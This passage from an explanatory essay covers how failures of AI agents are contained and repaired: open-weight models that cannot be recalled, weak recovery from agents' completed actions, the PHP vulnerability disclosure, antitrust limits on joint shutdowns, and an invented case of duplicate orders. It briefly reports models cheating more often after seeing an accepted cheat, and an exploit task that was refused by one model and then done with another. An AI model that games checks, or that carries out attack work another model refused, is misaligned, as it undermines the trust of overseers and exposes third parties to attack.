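Most agent failures would have no natural deadline like 1 January 2000. A provider can set a date to withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can withdraw an *open-weight* model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work and anyone can run a copy. Vaid ran two such models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics card, and both were more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Their developers could publish corrected versions, but each organisation running an old copy would have to replace it.

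Operators may also disagree about who should act, as they did over STDIO.

The hardest damage to repair may be in other organisations' systems, where an agent's mistaken payments and orders remain even after its operator has corrected the agent. Reversing them may require *compensation*, a new action that cancels the effect of the old one, such as a refund.

So far, agent software can rarely compensate for actions its agents have already completed in outside systems. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, reviewed public evidence on 50 agent systems, 38 in practical use and 12 built for research. None of the 38 could compensate for such actions. Three of the research systems had tested ways of doing so, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using them in real work.

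Recovery often failed even on the user's own machine. Hapuarachchi found 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the result was unclear in 10. Only one of 15 attempts to undo an agent's changes fully worked. One user of the coding tool Aider lost some of their own unsaved work when they undid a bad edit. A user of another tool, Kilo Code, found that its "revert" function undid the main agent's changes but not those of the agents working under it.

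These figures don't show how often recovery features fail in general. For 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users was reports on GitHub, where people usually write because something has gone wrong. The figures are still a reason for concern, because reversing an action in another company's system is harder than restoring a file on one's own computer.

A serious flaw in a popular agent would therefore most likely follow a course similar to that of the DNS flaw. The main vendors would fix it quickly, but some systems would stay unpatched for a long time. The clean-up could be harder, however, because an agent with access to payments or orders can leave mistakes with many outside organisations, and patching the agent does not find them.

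### Less time to prepare in secret

The DNS vendors had fourteen weeks to prepare their fixes in secret. AI makes such secrecy harder, because an attacker needs less information and less time to work out a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that probes reached a website about ten minutes after developers had shared a patch for discussion. Developers normally discuss a patch for a few days and may not release it for a week or two. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Madhavapeddy's own agents could find the flaw from a rough description. When Claude Fable refused the task, Madhavapeddy used DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker blocked by one provider's safeguards may simply switch to another model.

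A larger test came in October 2026 with two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. Under the right conditions, an attacker could take control of a server without logging in. A PHP developer had found the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team considered several fixes, but all had drawbacks, and some required changes to many outside extensions, which seemed impossible to coordinate. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls this a "structural failure" and says the team is moving towards majority decisions.

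On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack on flaws in PHP. Researchers at Wiz, who also studied the flaws, said AI had let one person do in a week what would once have taken a top team months (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). After Calif's report, the PHP developers had to prepare a fix and distribute it to those who needed it.

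The PHP project publishes source code, but most users get PHP through distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) describes how the project gave these distributors the patch early so they could all release it together. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large hosting companies, and firewall providers such as Cloudflare prepared rules to protect websites that were slow to update.

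The flaws' identifying numbers leaked on 20 October, and PHP released the fixes the next day. Chainguard, which supplies secure versions of open-source software, had published patched copies more than six hours before the agreed time. This protected its customers but gave attackers a chance to study the patch while others were still waiting. Chainguard's chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified the decision. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (2026), Barnes replied that those reports did not hold up. Other evidence did show attacks before the release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October.

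Even so, the secrecy helped a lot. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, had expected a wave of mass hacking, but it didn't come in the first days. Whittaker credits the coordination and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. Many servers were still unpatched at the end of October.

A flaw in MCP's official software kits would pose a similar problem, because the developers of many products would have to include the corrected kit in their own releases. Telling more of them in advance would protect more users on the first day but increase the risk of a leak. If 40 companies each had a 99% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them would keep it would be only about 67%. A flaw in a hosted model would require much less secrecy, since the provider can fix it before telling anyone.

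### Antitrust law and shared alerts

Rival companies that plan a response together also have to consider competition law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, somewhat like the exemption the 1998 Y2K disclosure act gave companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

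The PHP repair gives Altman's view some support. OpenAI and Wiz, which Google owns, both helped with it, and the work continued after the lawsuit began. But they were helping an independent project fix its software. If several AI companies agreed to switch off a profitable feature on the same day, even to stop a spreading failure, that would look more like the kind of agreement the subscribers allege. The companies' lawyers might want to settle whether it was such an agreement before approving the shutdown, and the failure could spread widely in the meantime.

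Written guidance from regulators could help, especially if it specified in advance what companies may tell one another during an incident and when they may suspend a service together. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. However, guidance from American regulators could not stop private lawsuits or bind courts in other countries.

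The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, could help companies learn of failures sooner. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert also may not lead to a fix. AIR told Microsoft about Plugin4Shell in June, but no fix for Copilot had been reported by late September.

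### One failure across four organisations

In this invented example, a supermarket chain's AI agent orders stock from a wholesaler. The agent comes from one company, and an independent developer wrote the tool server that sends the orders. If a connection drops, the agent sends the order again, and the server is supposed to recognise the repeat. One night, the developer releases an update that accidentally removes this check.

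| Hour | What happens | Who is waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty update goes live, and some orders start going through twice. | Nobody knows there is a fault. |
| 3 | The wholesaler's own agent accepts the orders and books lorries. Its log shows valid orders from a regular customer. | Still nobody. |
| 9 | Warehouse staff notice unusually large orders. | The wholesaler waits for the chain's buying office to open. |
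| 11 | The chain finds the duplicates and stops its agent within 20 minutes. | Other shops that use the same server don't know about the fault. |
| 13 | The agent vendor reproduces the problem and concludes that the server should have caught the repeats. | The vendor waits for the developer, who is asleep in another time zone. |
| 19 | The developer replies that an agent should never resend an order without asking. | Users wait while the two disagree. |
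| 22 | The vendor blocks the server for all its own customers. | Shops with other vendors' agents are still exposed. |
| 27 | The developer restores the check on the hosted server. | Shops that run their own copies have to update them. |
| 30 | The wholesaler asks its customers which orders were mistakes. | It waits for each customer to check. |
| 80 | The last customer replies. | The companies still have to agree who pays for the spoiled food. |

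Once the chain knows about the problem, it completes its repair in 20 minutes, but this can't stop duplicate orders from other shops. The vendor can block the server without the developer's consent, but it loses several hours because it thinks the developer should make the repair. Even after the developer makes it, the wholesaler can't simply cancel every order that appears twice, since a shop may have wanted a second delivery. By the time the wholesaler's customers have checked their orders, some of the chilled food has spoiled.

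A unique number on each order could have prevented most of this. The agent would use the same number when it resent an order, and the wholesaler would reject any order whose number it had already received. But the vendor would have to add the number, the developer pass it on, and the wholesaler check it, and none of them would gain anything by acting alone.
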